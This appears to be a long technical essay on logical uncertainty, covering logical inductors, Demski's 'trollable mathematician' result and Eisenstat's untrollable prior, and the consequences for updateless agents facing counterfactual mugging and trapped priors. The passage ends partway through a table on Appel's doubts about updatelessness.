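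The important choice was therefore how to define exploitation. Garrabrant and colleagues counted profits under every assignment that PA's theorems leave open, which committed them to treating nonstandard models as possible. Other researchers have made non-dogmatism a goal in its own right. For instance, *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, devised by Sam Eisenstat, that keeps the probabilities of undecided sentences away from 0 and 1 whatever order the proofs arrive in.

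### Certain error or lasting doubt

Both kinds of reasoner can give positive probability to an existence claim while giving probability 0 to every particular case. If c is 0.9, a logical inductor gives probability 10% to "some number encodes a contradiction in PA" and probability 0 to each number doing so. An approximable reasoner with Π1 convergence makes the same mistake one quantifier higher. It is certain that its guesses for δ eventually stay below some fraction smaller than 1, but PA refutes this for every particular fraction and starting stage, so if the reasoner accepts PA's theorems, it rejects every case.

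Partial doubt seems better than ruling out a true sentence, because the reasoner can recover from it. Conditioning cannot raise a probability of 0, so a reasoner that has ruled out a true Π2 sentence cannot later adopt it as an axiom by conditioning. A logical inductor can condition on any sentence that PA does not refute. The resulting prices form a logical inductor for PA with the new axiom, with all the same guarantees.

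The two kinds of reasoner also differ in where they make errors. According to MIRI's abstract, a reasoner with Π1 convergence fails on "short" true Π2 sentences. A logical inductor can also be badly wrong, since for any ε > 0 some true universal sentence has a limiting probability below ε. But by the complexity bound, only true sentences with a complexity of more than 100 bits can have a limiting probability below C · 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an inductor can doubt short truths only to a limited degree.

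Demski first argued for certainty about universal sentences in the case of a reasoner's trust in its own axioms, and the argument is strongest there. A logical inductor over PA believes only that no contradiction will appear within any computable time. That is enough to predict the result of any search that someone could carry out, but not to prove theorems that depend on Con(PA).

Someone who trusts PA can supply the missing belief by conditioning on Con(PA), then on the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and so on. An inductor gives positive probability to all of these infinitely many statements being true together, because it does so for every list of sentences that a program can produce and that is consistent with PA. No such list contains every true universal sentence, so however many axioms one adds in this way, the inductor's limiting probability for some true universal sentence is still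 below 1.

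## Updating a computable prior on proved sentences

A logical inductor improves its probabilities by computing for longer. A stricter Bayesian would choose a prior once and then condition on each theorem once it is proved. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* notes that these procedures generally give different results, and asks whether conditioning alone could be enough.

A fully coherent prior can't be computable, and it can't learn from proved sentences because it already gives every theorem probability 1. The usual compromise is propositional coherence, which requires the prior to obey the laws of probability for "and", "or", "not" and "implies" but treats any sentence that begins with a quantifier as a single unanalysed block. Such a prior gives "φ or not φ" probability 1 but may give "for every x, x = x" a lower probability. It can be computable because a truth table shows whether a finite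 list of sentences is propositionally consistent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that giving up consistency with a rich theory leads to pathological behaviour as the reasoner conditions on more and more mathematical truths.

### A theorem that halves the odds

Demski identified the pathology in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. Someone who announces nothing but theorems of PA can push the probability of an undecided sentence A as close to 0 or 1 as they like. Demski calls this person a troll. The simplest version of the result, whose proof he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that the prior P

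- is computable;
- is propositionally coherent;
- gives every theorem of PA a positive probability, so that conditioning on it is always possible.

The proof needs a lemma: if P(A) is positive, PA has a theorem B with P(B given A) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise, Demski argues, the test "is P(B given A) above 1/2?" would separate the sentences that PA proves from those it refutes, and no program can do that. Strictly, a program can't always tell whether a number is above 1/2, but a margin of error repairs the argument:

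1. For any sentence S, estimate P(S given A) to within 0.1. Answer "yes" if the estimate is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. This program always answers.
2. As with the proof that no computable distribution is coherent, self-reference yields a sentence λ that PA settles and the program gets wrong.
3. If PA proves λ, the program answered "no", so P(λ given A) is at most 0.6. If PA refutes λ, the program answered "yes", so P(not λ given A) is at most 0.6. Either way, some theorem B1 has probability at most 0.6 given A.
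4. Repeat the argument with "A and B1" in place of A to get a theorem B2. (If "A and B1" has probability 0, B1 is already good enough.) The theorem "B1 and B2" has probability at most 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 given A.

More rounds produce theorems that are as improbable given A as one likes.

Since B is a theorem, so is "A implies B". Suppose the troll announces this implication. It eliminates the cases in which A is true and B false, and keeps every case in which A is false. The new odds of A are therefore

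P(A and B) / P(not A) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(not A),

which is at most half the old odds. The updated distribution still meets the hypotheses, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the step. If A starts at 1/2 and each B has a conditional probability of exactly 1/2, the first three announcements have these effects:

| Implications announced | Odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
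| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/9 |

To raise the probability of A, the troll lowers that of "not A" by announcing "not A implies B" for suitable theorems B.

Demski compares this to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, the result that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. People who find that conclusion unbelievable may come to doubt the axiom. The troll's version is less reasonable, because B is provable and the reasoner just doesn't know it. The troll has to reveal that A implies B without revealing B, because once B is announced, "A implies B" adds no information and its effect on A disappears.

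### How far the order matters

Conditioning on a finite set of theorems gives the same result in any order. Order matters only because there are infinitely many theorems, and at any stage most have not yet been conditioned on.

The order in which theorems are proved would not matter if the prior gave positive probability to all the theorems of PA being true together, because the probability of A would then converge to its probability given all of them. But applying the lemma repeatedly shows that this joint probability is 0 for every computable prior. In *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, Bienvenu and Porter (2014) describe a more general fact, that no randomised algorithm has a positive chance of producing a completion of PA. They also prove that the chance of such an algorithm getting the first n answers right falls to 0 at a rate one can bound in advance.

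Suppose the prior gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA. Then for any completion of PA, some order of announcing the theorems makes the reasoner's probabilities converge to 1 for every sentence in the completion and to 0 for every other sentence. To construct this order, at step n let σ be the conjunction of the first n sentences of the completion. The speaker announces "not σ implies B", where B is a theorem so improbable given "not σ" that the announcement raises σ's probability above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and keeps it there after the next theorem on some standard list is announced. The speaker then announces that next theorem and moves on to step n + 1. By switching between two completions, the speaker can instead make some probabilities oscillate forever.

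True arithmetic is one of these completions, so a speaker who knew every arithmetical truth could lead the reasoner to all of them by announcing only theorems of PA. No program could choose these announcements, because the reasoner's successive probabilities would then be computable guesses that converge to arithmetical truth, which is impossible.

A bad order needs much less skill. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, from May 2016, Demski considers a troll who simply goes through the theorems B1, B2, B3 and so on, announcing "A implies B1", "A implies B2", "A implies B3". After n announcements, the odds of A are the original odds multiplied by

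P(B1 and B2 and ... and Bn given A),

which tends to 0. The same list defeats every prior of this kind, including one with far more computing power than the troll. It might seem that the reasoner could protect itself by learning to predict the list, since an announcement it fully expects changes nothing. But expecting the announcements quickly enough to keep the product above 0 would mean giving positive probability to a completion of PA.

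A reasoner can protect itself by proving the theorems before the troll announces them, as long as the troll doesn't influence which ones it looks for. The order of proofs then comes from the reasoner's own theorem prover. Demski's real concern was this order. The troll only stands for a bad one, and in 2016 he did not know how an agent should choose a good one. A bad order can also make the reasoner almost certain of a sentence that PA later refutes, so the problem matters even if opinions about undecidable sentences don't.

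Demski had found the problem using a more elaborate prior, which conditions on "PA proves B" instead of on B and assumes that whatever PA proves is true. The troll then lowers the probability of "PA does not refute A". Under the prior's assumption, A implies this sentence, so A's probability falls too. This works only while it is uncertain under the prior whether PA refutes A, but Demski shows that this always remains uncertain for some sentences, and the troll can make their probabilities oscillate forever.

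He had wanted updates on proofs to be Bayesian so that an agent would approve in advance of how its later self would use a new proof. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, from June 2016, he decided that this approval requires less. An agent can trust its later self in the sense that

P(φ given that its later probability for φ is p) = p,

without being able to say now how a particular proof will change that later probability. The later calculation may simply be too complicated to foresee. This removes one reason for conditioning on theorems in the first place.

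### The same step without computability

The halving step can also cause trouble for priors that no program can calculate. Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, considered functions that take any consistent theory T, finite or infinite, and any sentence s, and return a probability P(s given T). He required that

- if T proves that exactly one of several sentences is true, their probabilities given T add up to 1;
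- P(s and r given T) = P(r given T) × P(s given T and r);
- if s proves every sentence in T, then adding T to another theory R does not lower the probability of s.

Garrabrant proved that any such function gives probability 1 to some sentence given a theory that does not prove it.

The proof starts with a sentence s that the axioms leave undecided. Each step uses a sentence r such that the theory so far proves neither "s implies r" nor "s implies not r". If "s and r" is less probable than "s and not r", the step adds "s implies r". Otherwise it adds "s implies not r". Either addition at least halves the odds of s. All the additions together form one infinite theory. "Not s" proves each addition, so by the third requirement "not s" is at least as probable given the whole theory as at any finite step. Its probability must therefore be 1, unless s had an extreme probability from the start. But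 the theory does not prove "not s", because every addition left s possible.

The added implications here are new assumptions, whereas a troll may announce only theorems. The result therefore concerns conditioning on arbitrary theories, and several commenters questioned whether a reasoner must do that. János Kramár disputed that a good conditional probability should accept theories that no program can list. His objection is reasonable because the impossibility does not hold for finite theories. Demski's 2012 prior gives every consistent sentence positive probability, and ordinary conditioning on finite theories then meets all three requirements without assigning probability 1 to any unproved sentence.

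Benja Fallenstein replied that one could run the construction on a new predicate that the axioms don't constrain. A program that could compute the probabilities the prior assigns to sentences about that predicate could then list the infinite theory. She found it worrying to exclude such cases, because a reasoner ought to have views about computations that use more resources than its own.

Charlie Steiner remarked that Garrabrant's demand is basically the opposite of the Gaifman condition. The Gaifman condition requires certainty in a universal sentence given all its instances, even without a proof, and Garrabrant wanted to forbid such certainty. Steiner also derived the third requirement from the other two, but Garrabrant answered that the derivation works only when T is finite. Garrabrant left open whether the theorem holds without the third requirement.

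### Conditioning on the announcement

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that trolling works because the reasoner ignores where its information comes from. If someone shows you red balls from a ball pit, your conclusion should depend on whether they are picking at random. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's prior, which includes a very simple assumption about the source of the reasoner's information.

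The prior is Demski's 2012 sampling process, made computable by replacing the search for contradictions with a truth-table check. The process draws sentences from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive probability, and adds each one to a list if it is propositionally consistent with those already there. Each draw settles a given sentence ψ with a probability of at least μ(ψ) + μ(not ψ). If both weights are 0.01, the chance that ψ is still open after 500 draws is below 0.00005, so a program can calculate the probability of ψ very accurately by working through the possible outcomes of those draws.

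Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which the reasoner receives sentences. When the nth proof to arrive is a proof of ψ, the reasoner conditions on "the nth sentence on the list is ψ", which contains more information than ψ alone.

Suppose that neither ψ nor its negation contradicts the announcements so far. The chance that ψ comes next is μ(ψ) divided by the total weight of the sentences still allowed. That total is at most 1, so the chance is at least μ(ψ). Likewise, "not ψ" comes next with a probability of at least μ(not ψ). Therefore

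μ(ψ) ≤ P(ψ) ≤ 1 − μ(not ψ)

for as long as ψ is undecided. The bounds do not depend on what nature has announced, so no choice of theorems can push P(ψ) past them.

For example, suppose A and "not A" have weight 1/4 each, B1 and "not B1" 1/8 each, B2 and "not B2" 1/16 each, and so on. All other sentences, including the implications, have negligible weight. Under the prior, A, B1, B2 and the rest initially behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. A troll then announces "A implies B1", "A implies B2" and so on.

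| Implications announced | P(A), conditioning on the implications | P(A), conditioning on the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.380 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.363 |
| more and more | tends to 0 | tends to 0.347 |

The figure 0.417 is an average over which of the four sentences about A and B1 comes next. It is A with probability 1/3, "not A" with probability 1/3, and B1 or "not B1" with probability 1/6 each. "Not B1" now refutes A, while B1 returns the probability of A to 1/2, so the total is 1/3 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 5/12. "A implies B1" therefore counts against A only because "not B1" might be announced later. The weights of all sentences add up to 1, which limits how far the troll can lower the probability of A with further implications.

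The lemma about improbable theorems still applies to this prior, but the halving step fails because it assumes that the reasoner conditions on "A implies B" and nothing else. The prior is not designed to respect all the implications that PA proves, and the reasoner learns them only as nature announces them.

### Convergence in any order

The reasoner's probability for ψ also converges, whatever consistent sentences nature announces. This is obvious if an announcement eventually settles ψ. If none does, suppose μ(ψ) is 0.01. Some finite set of sentences includes ψ and has all but 0.0001 of the total weight. After some stage, nature announces no new logical relations between the sentences in this set. From then on, the reasoner's probability of drawing ψ before any sentence outside the set is at least 0.01/0.0101, or about 99%. Later announcements about outside sentences can therefore change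 P(ψ) only slightly, and a larger finite set makes the possible change arbitrarily small.

The relations within a finite set depend on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order, so the limit doesn't depend on the order either. If nature announces all the theorems of PA, the limit is a coherent distribution. It equals Demski's 2012 prior, started from PA with sentences drawn from μ, because the announcements gradually supply the consistency checks that the truth table omits.

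Readers of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn presentation of the result, raised two reservations. One was that the bounds are tight for only a few sentences. At most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and for nearly all others the bounds allow the probability to swing across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. This seems arbitrary when infinitely many sentences are essentially alike, as in an induction argument. Convergence prevents the probability of any one sentence from making large swings forever, but a single swing can still be large.

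The other was that the reasoner never learns how the speaker selects sentences. The bounds hold even against an adversary, but after a thousand implications chosen by that adversary, the reasoner still expects the next sentence to come from μ. One commenter called this way of avoiding trolls "a bit cheaty".

However, a computable reasoner that believes everything the speaker will ever announce is true can never become more than 50% confident that the speaker will eventually announce every theorem of PA. Suppose it gave this a probability of 0.6. It would then have to give each theorem at least 0.6 and each sentence that PA refutes at most 0.4. A program could use this gap to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

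*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, from February 2018, tries to let the reasoner learn more, including regularities such as that a certain machine outputs only truths. It samples programs that accept or reject lists of sentences within a time limit, and drops those that reject what nature has announced. An acknowledged gap is that a rule that has fitted every announcement so far may later reject both a sentence and its negation, so the reasoner can become nearly certain that a correct rule will one day stop applying.

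### No certainty about unprovable universal truths

The bounds that stop a troll also prevent Π1 convergence. Let U be a true universal sentence that PA does not prove. PA doesn't refute U either, so no list of PA's theorems settles it, and at every stage

P(U) ≤ 1 − μ(not U).

If μ gives the negation of Con(PA) a weight of 0.001, the probability of Con(PA) never rises above 0.999. Checking more instances of Con(PA) does not help, because each true instance is another theorem.

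A program can list the theorems of PA, so the limiting distribution is approximable as well as coherent. By the earlier result about such distributions, for any ε > 0 it gives some true universal sentence U a probability below ε. Any such U must have weight μ(U) below ε, because μ(U) is a lower bound on its limiting probability.

A trollable reasoner could in principle do better than Eisenstat's, since a speaker who knew every arithmetical truth could make it certain of all of them by announcing PA's theorems in the right order. Eisenstat's reasoner reaches the same limit in every order, so neither such a speaker nor a troll could change that limit by choosing the order. To become certain of Con(PA), the reasoner would need to hear a sentence that PA does not prove, such as Con(PA) itself.

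## What follows for an agent whose logical prior is fixed

An agent that acts on its logical prior can lose when the prior is wrong. How it loses depends on what stays fixed, because "fixed prior" can mean three different designs.

| Agent | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | The code that calculates the probabilities | The probabilities, as the code runs for longer |
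| Conditioning agent | The initial distribution | The list of proved sentences on which the agent conditions |
| Logically updateless agent | The early distribution by which the agent ranks policies | Only the actions, where the chosen policy makes them depend on new findings |

A logical inductor is a fixed program. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use one to track how the price of "the opponent cooperates" changes as more theorems are proved. Eisenstat's prior is for an agent that conditions. The logically updateless agent needs more explanation, because it keeps using odds that its own calculations have made out of date.

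### A coin made from a digit of π

The usual illustration is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. After tails, Omega asks a person for $100. After heads, Omega gives the person $10,000, but only if they would have paid the $100 after tails. A person who has just seen tails gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, the same person would want to commit to paying, because that policy is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950 on average.

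In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Vladimir Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd, gives $10,000 to agents that would have paid had it been even. An agent that assigns equal odds to the two cases before calculating the digit values the policy of paying at $4,950. The digit is 8, so once the agent has calculated it, the odd case is a contradiction.

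Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, recommends paying after an ordinary coin toss. A policy assigns an action to every possible observation. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and follows it whatever it observes. A logically updateless agent treats mathematics the same way and keeps giving the odd case its original weight of 1/2.

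*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explains why anyone would want a fixed logical prior, using the example of an AI that cannot yet calculate the digit and has to write a successor that can.

1. The AI has one thing to decide, which is whether the successor pays when Omega asks.
2. Choosing "pay" amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
3. An AI that gives the digit even odds accepts this bet, so it writes a successor that pays.
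4. If the AI itself would refuse after calculating the digit, it has a reason to replace itself now. An agent that keeps its original logical probabilities has no such reason.

The post calls its conclusion startling because the same reasoning seems to commit an agent to bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* applies the idea to a deal between two agents, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. The millionth digit of π determines which of them controls the universe. The winner can make 10¹⁰ of its own product or 10²⁰ of the loser's. Before they know the digit, both would agree that the winner should make the loser's product, because a 50% chance of 10²⁰ is better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. Once they know it, the winner has nothing to gain by keeping the agreement. Dai left the answer open and compared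 the problem to that of two people building an AI together, who must either fix the weights of their goals now or let the AI settle them later, when it knows more.

A logically updateless agent can still calculate. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* says that it should pay in the mugging but work out the digit if someone offers it a straightforward bet. The algorithm in the notes gets this result by ranking policies, so it chooses a program to run rather than an answer. Suppose a correct guess about the digit's parity wins $100 and a wrong one loses $100. Under the prior, "guess odd" is worth nothing on average, while "calculate the digit and guess accordingly" is worth $100 because it wins whether the digit is odd or even.

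Dai also questioned whether the mugging is well defined. To decide whether to reward the agent when the digit is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Nesov suggested replacing the part of the agent's program that computes the parity with the opposite answer and running the rest. Dai replied that the result depends on how Omega makes this replacement, so there is no objective fact about what the agent would have done. This problem doesn't arise if Omega only predicts how the agent would respond when told that the digit is even, since Omega can run the agent on that input.

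### How each agent goes wrong

The Sawin–Demski theorem applies directly to a fixed program because the program's successive probabilities are computable guesses. If these probabilities converge and obey the existential and negation rules, the program gives either some true universal sentence a limiting probability below 1 or some true Π2 sentence a limiting probability of 0.

In a single game against another program, running the opponent to the end shows whether it cooperates. But in an endless series of games, "the opponent cooperates in every round" is a universal sentence, and "the opponent cooperates in infinitely many rounds" is a Π2 sentence. Suppose an agent that meets the theorem's four premises faces an opponent that contains a copy of the agent's program. The opponent calculates, stage by stage, the agent's probability that the opponent cooperates infinitely often. It defects until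 that probability falls below 1/2 and then cooperates once. It defects again until a later stage at which the probability is below 1/3, cooperates once, and so on.

The opponent cooperates infinitely often, but the agent's probability that it does so tends to 0, by the same reasoning as for the self-referential sentence γ. This example is an inference from the theorem.

These limits also apply to a conditioning agent if its prior is computable, a program supplies the proofs, and its probabilities converge. A sentence with a prior probability of exactly 0 also stays at 0, because conditioning cannot raise it. Conditioning can still raise a probability that only tends to 0. If it is one in a billion when the agent accepts the sentence as an axiom, conditioning raises it to 1.

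The theorem does not restrict a logically updateless agent in this way, because the agent's prior never changes and so never moves towards the truth. A prior that gives even odds on a digit of π already violates both coherence and certainty about true universal sentences. The agent needs this violation in order to pay Omega, since an agent with a coherent prior would be certain of the digit from the start and would refuse. No computable prior is coherent anyway, and here the lack of coherence is partly an advantage.

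The disadvantage is that the agent keeps the whole early distribution, including parts that nobody would choose to keep. If the prior gives a theorem B probability 1/2 because its proof is long, then every later choice between policies gives half its weight to cases in which B is false. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call such a prior "terrible" and point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it has had no time to compute.

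Fixing the prior at a later stage would remove many such errors, but it would also remove uncertainty that the agent needs for the mugging. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* describes an extreme case. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that has been given no theorems. A powerful one still loses its uncertainty about distant digits of π once it has been given enough earlier digits, because a short program generates them all. This happens even if the inductor has no information that it is reasoning about PA.

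### Two bets

The theorems concern probabilities, but combined with the rule of maximising expected value, they also have consequences for bets. Sawin and Demski do not draw these consequences in their abstract.

Suppose an agent gives a true Π2 sentence γ probability 0. If a ticket costs s dollars and pays W dollars if γ is true, the agent's expected gain from buying it is 0 × W − s. This is negative for every positive price, so the agent would refuse to pay one cent for a ticket that pays a billion dollars. If it gives the negation of γ probability 1, it would also bet everything it owns that γ is false to win one cent.

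A fixed program may assign γ a positive probability at every stage, so it comes to refuse bets on γ only gradually. It turns down a $1 ticket that pays a million dollars once the probability falls permanently below one in a million. It may accept a ticket with a larger prize for longer, but for any fixed prize and price there is a stage after which it always refuses.

Suppose another agent never raises its probability for a true universal sentence U above 0.9. Someone offers it a ticket that costs 95 cents and pays $1 if U is true. The agent's expected gain is at most 90 − 95 = −5 cents, so it refuses, however many instances of U it has checked.

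| Price of a $1 ticket | Agent with P(γ) = 0 | Agent with P(U) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | Refuses | Buys |
| 89 cents | Refuses | Buys |
| 95 cents | Refuses | Refuses |

A better offer would correct the second agent's mistake about price, but no offer would change the first agent's decision. This favours doubt over false certainty, but 0.9 is only an example. A coherent fixed program assigns some true universal sentences probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, and it would turn down tickets on those even at very low prices.

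A logically updateless agent can avoid some of these losses with a policy such as "look for a proof, and buy the ticket if you find one". This policy works for theorems of PA. If PA does not prove U, the agent will never find a proof, and the early probability of U determines what the agent pays at every later date.

### Replacing the agent with a better one

An agent that understood the theorem might try to get around it by building a successor with different probabilities. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that the general question of when a "predecessor" agent will choose to modify a "successor" is known as the tiling problem.

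Suppose a program M replaces itself with a successor chosen by a computable rule. Let N be the program that gives M's probabilities before the replacement and the successor's probabilities afterward. N is a single program that somebody could have written at the start. If N meets the four premises, it has its own true sentence γ whose limiting probability under N is 0.

Adding M's own γ to the successor as an axiom only moves the mistake to another sentence. Replacing the agent repeatedly, even forever, does not help either, because the whole sequence of agents is still one program, N, whose probability at stage n is that of the agent in charge at stage n. Endless replacement might keep N's probabilities from converging, and the theorem would then not apply, but N would never settle on a probability for some sentences.

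This argument is also an inference from the theorem. It does not show that replacement is useless, since a successor may make fewer mistakes or make them on more remote sentences. A successor may also give up certainty about universal truths, which avoids the zeros but leaves it permanently in doubt about those truths.

Garrabrant took a related view of successive agents, but considered goals instead of probabilities. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, he argued that an agent whose past and future selves never conflict needs one centre of control throughout its life. This is easy when the agent learns from ordinary observations, because the first agent can choose a simple policy and later ones can follow it blindly. But when the agent learns mathematics, its later selves are smarter than the first. The first agent must then choose a complicated program it does not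 understand, and the later agents must use their greater power on behalf of a centre simple enough for the first to follow.

### Information from outside

Real agents receive observations, so the choice of a successor need not follow a computable rule. One might hope that this outside information removes the difficulty.

An agent that tosses coins and meets the four premises also gives some true Π2 sentence a limiting probability of zero, with probability 1. Suppose instead that, with some positive chance, a coin-tossing agent met the premises and gave every true Π2 sentence a positive limiting probability. By a standard fact about probability, some finite run of opening tosses would raise this chance to at least 90%. After those tosses, a Π2 sentence would be true exactly when the agent gave it a positive limiting probability on more than half of the possible continuations, weighted by their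 chances. This condition has Σ2 form, so the true Π2 sentences would form a Σ2 set, which is impossible.

If the agent received correct answers to every halting question, it would no longer face the dilemma for universal and Π2 sentences, but it would face the same dilemma one level up the arithmetical hierarchy, for Π2 and Π3 sentences.

A still stronger input could give the agent the truth value of every arithmetical sentence, so the agent could judge every such sentence correctly. But once its language had a symbol for the input, Gödel's method would produce sentences about the input and the agent's own probabilities, and the same theorem would apply to those sentences.

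The agent would also have to know that it could trust the input. If an answer was that a program runs forever, the agent could not in general check it, and a million correct answers would not rule out a mistake in the next one.

### Whether the mistakes matter

A defender of Π1 convergence could reply that the sentences with probability 0 will never affect a decision. This is a strong reply for an agent that cares only about a finite future or discounts later events steeply enough. Whether the opponent cooperates in infinitely many rounds does not determine what happens in the first million. An agent could wrongly believe that cooperation will eventually stop and still predict each of those million rounds correctly.

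The reply is weaker for an agent whose goals directly concern the endless future. Programmers often want guarantees such as "for every request, there is a time at which the system answers it", which is a Π2 sentence if the system runs forever. A designer who gave a true guarantee of this kind probability 0 would reject a good system. The designer cannot fix this by listing exceptions, because no approximable procedure can identify all the true sentences that are assigned probability 0.

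A proof from axioms that both sides accept could settle a bet on γ, even though finite evidence does not settle Π2 sentences in general, so the agent might still lose something by refusing the ticket. The probability it assigns to γ also matters if the bet is never settled, because an agent that ranks policies by expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, whether or not anyone will ever verify the outcome.

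The most direct reply is to choose a non-dogmatic prior, which gives positive probability to every sentence that PA leaves open. This removes the first bet but not the second. It also creates a problem for a logically updateless agent, because a prior that rules out very little gives weight to many strange hypotheses, and the agent never lowers that weight.

### Broad priors that never learn

Demski described this problem in August 2024 in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. His example is a prior that gives probability 1/2 to living on Earth and 1/2 to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to update on what they see. Suppose Omega offers the $100 mugging on Earth. Paying is worth half of $4,950, and refusing is worth half the lizards' reward. An updateless agent therefore refuses Omega whenever the reward exceeds $4,950, even after years on Earth without seeing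 a lizard.

Making Lizard World less probable only means that the lizards have to offer more, about $4.9 million at a probability of 0.1%. A broad prior contains many such worlds, and the rewards offered in some of them may be enormous. Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, but that UDT with a broad prior may never act on what it has learned.

He also imagined Omega returning every week with the same offer about the same coin. The costs and the hypothetical benefits grow in proportion, so UDT keeps paying $100 a week forever. Demski expected this to make many readers uneasy, and even more uneasy if the coin is a digit of π.

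He considered one remedy, "eventual learning", without fully endorsing it. The agent still ranks policies by a prior, but the prior takes in old information after a delay, so the agent eventually updates on every fact. Such an agent pays Omega for a while and then stops. If a fixed program supplies the agent's beliefs, its choices come to depend on the program's limiting probabilities. In the long run, the agent is therefore left with either false certainty or lasting doubt, as any fixed program is.

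### Trapped priors

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argues that there is no prior-independent rule for what an agent should learn before it commits. He uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver known to be committed to going straight can make the other swerve. A driver who learns that the other has already committed does best to swerve, so each has a reason to commit before finding out what the other will do, but if both do this, they crash.

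Soto calls a prior trapped when it leads the agent to avoid the learning that would correct it. An agent may commit after a few seconds of thought because its crude early beliefs imply that further thought is dangerous. Soto is mainly concerned with how superintelligent AIs would bargain, and he doubts they would all reach compatible commitments.

Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness has nothing to do with fear of information. He held that learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted, and that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant unless another agent punishes it for knowing something.

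Soto accepted this description and restated the problem. The agent can learn whatever it likes, but its prior must determine in advance which of its actions will depend on what it learns. Different priors will determine this differently, and a bad prior may have disastrous results. Greater intelligence won't necessarily solve this, he added, because the other players become more intelligent too. He compared the problem to trying to beat a copy of oneself at Go.

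Yudkowsky's answer works well for possibilities to which the prior gives reasonable weight, but not for those to which it gives probability 0. Suppose the prior gives γ probability 0 and the agent considers the policy "if I see a convincing argument for γ, bet on γ". In every case with nonzero probability, γ is false and the bet loses. Under this prior, the best policy is therefore to ignore the argument, however convincing it will seem. This is the purest case of a trapped prior, although neither Soto nor Yudkowsky discusses it.

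A participant in the same discussion proposed that agents should update on their calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent would pay when Omega tosses a coin and refuse when Omega uses a digit of π. On mathematical questions, it would be a conditioning agent or a fixed program, with the limits already described. Soto doubted that one can cleanly separate calculations from observations, or that every agent would give up the possible advantages of logical commitments.

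### Revising the prior itself

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that an agent should sometimes replace its prior. The post is about agents that have failed to think of a possibility, which is different from giving it a low probability. When such an agent becomes aware of something new, it asks what prior it should have had from the start, given what it understands now, and follows the policy that is best under that prior.

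In the post's version of Chicken, Alice faces an opponent who can predict her. She plans to drive straight whatever happens, since a sensible opponent will foresee this and swerve. Then the opponent drives straight too, and she realizes for the first time that some opponents do so regardless of her plans. If her revised prior makes such an opponent likely enough, she swerves and avoids a crash.

This openness lets a sensible opponent who knows how Alice thinks exploit her by deliberately driving straight on, so that she takes them for the reckless type and gives way. The post shows that no approach can always be optimal under the revised prior and also immune to this kind of exploitation, and it favors optimality. It leaves open how to set a logical prior and whether to update on logical evidence.

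Revising a prior can give positive probability to a sentence that previously had none, which conditioning on new information cannot do. One of the original proposal's authors, commenting on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, named awareness of new possibilities and reflection on the principles for setting priors as two grounds for revision. Demski's own argument relies on something like the second. He imagines building an AI that should use the human prior, when there are two candidates for that prior and one would lead to catastrophe. Its designers would want the AI to find out which is right instead of compromising between them forever. He argues that people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

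Open-mindedness can therefore let an agent recover from assigning probability zero to a particular sentence. But the successor argument also applies to revisions. If a computable rule determines when and how to revise the prior, the rule and the successive priors form a single program. If the agent meets the four premises, it can correct each mistake it discovers and still be wrong about some true Π2 sentence in the limit.

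### Doubts about impossible worlds

In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Alex Appel questions whether an agent has to care about mathematically impossible worlds. In Appel's version of the mugging, Omega pays $2 if a distant binary digit is 1 and the agent would have paid $1 had the digit been 0. Suppose the agent already predicts the digit with near certainty. If it expects a 1, the policy of paying is worth about $2, and the agent adopts the policy because it expects never to have to pay. If it expects a 0, the same policy is worth about −$1, and the agent refuses.

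This agent collects Omega's money when the digit is 1 and loses nothing when it is 0. It succeeds by knowing the digit, without giving the false case any appreciable weight. But its success depends on how Omega simulates the false case. An agent may calculate the digit in many ways, some well hidden in its code. If Omega misses one of these calculations, the simulated agent still realises that the digit is 1 and pays. If Omega changes them all, the simulated agent believes the false digit and refuses. So two agents can get different rewards because of how they calculate the digit, which Appel considers unfair.

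Appel also shows that an agent can benefit from learning more before choosing a policy. Suppose a preliminary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the bit that Omega uses matches it 75% of the time.

| Policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Always pay | 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $1 = $0.50 |
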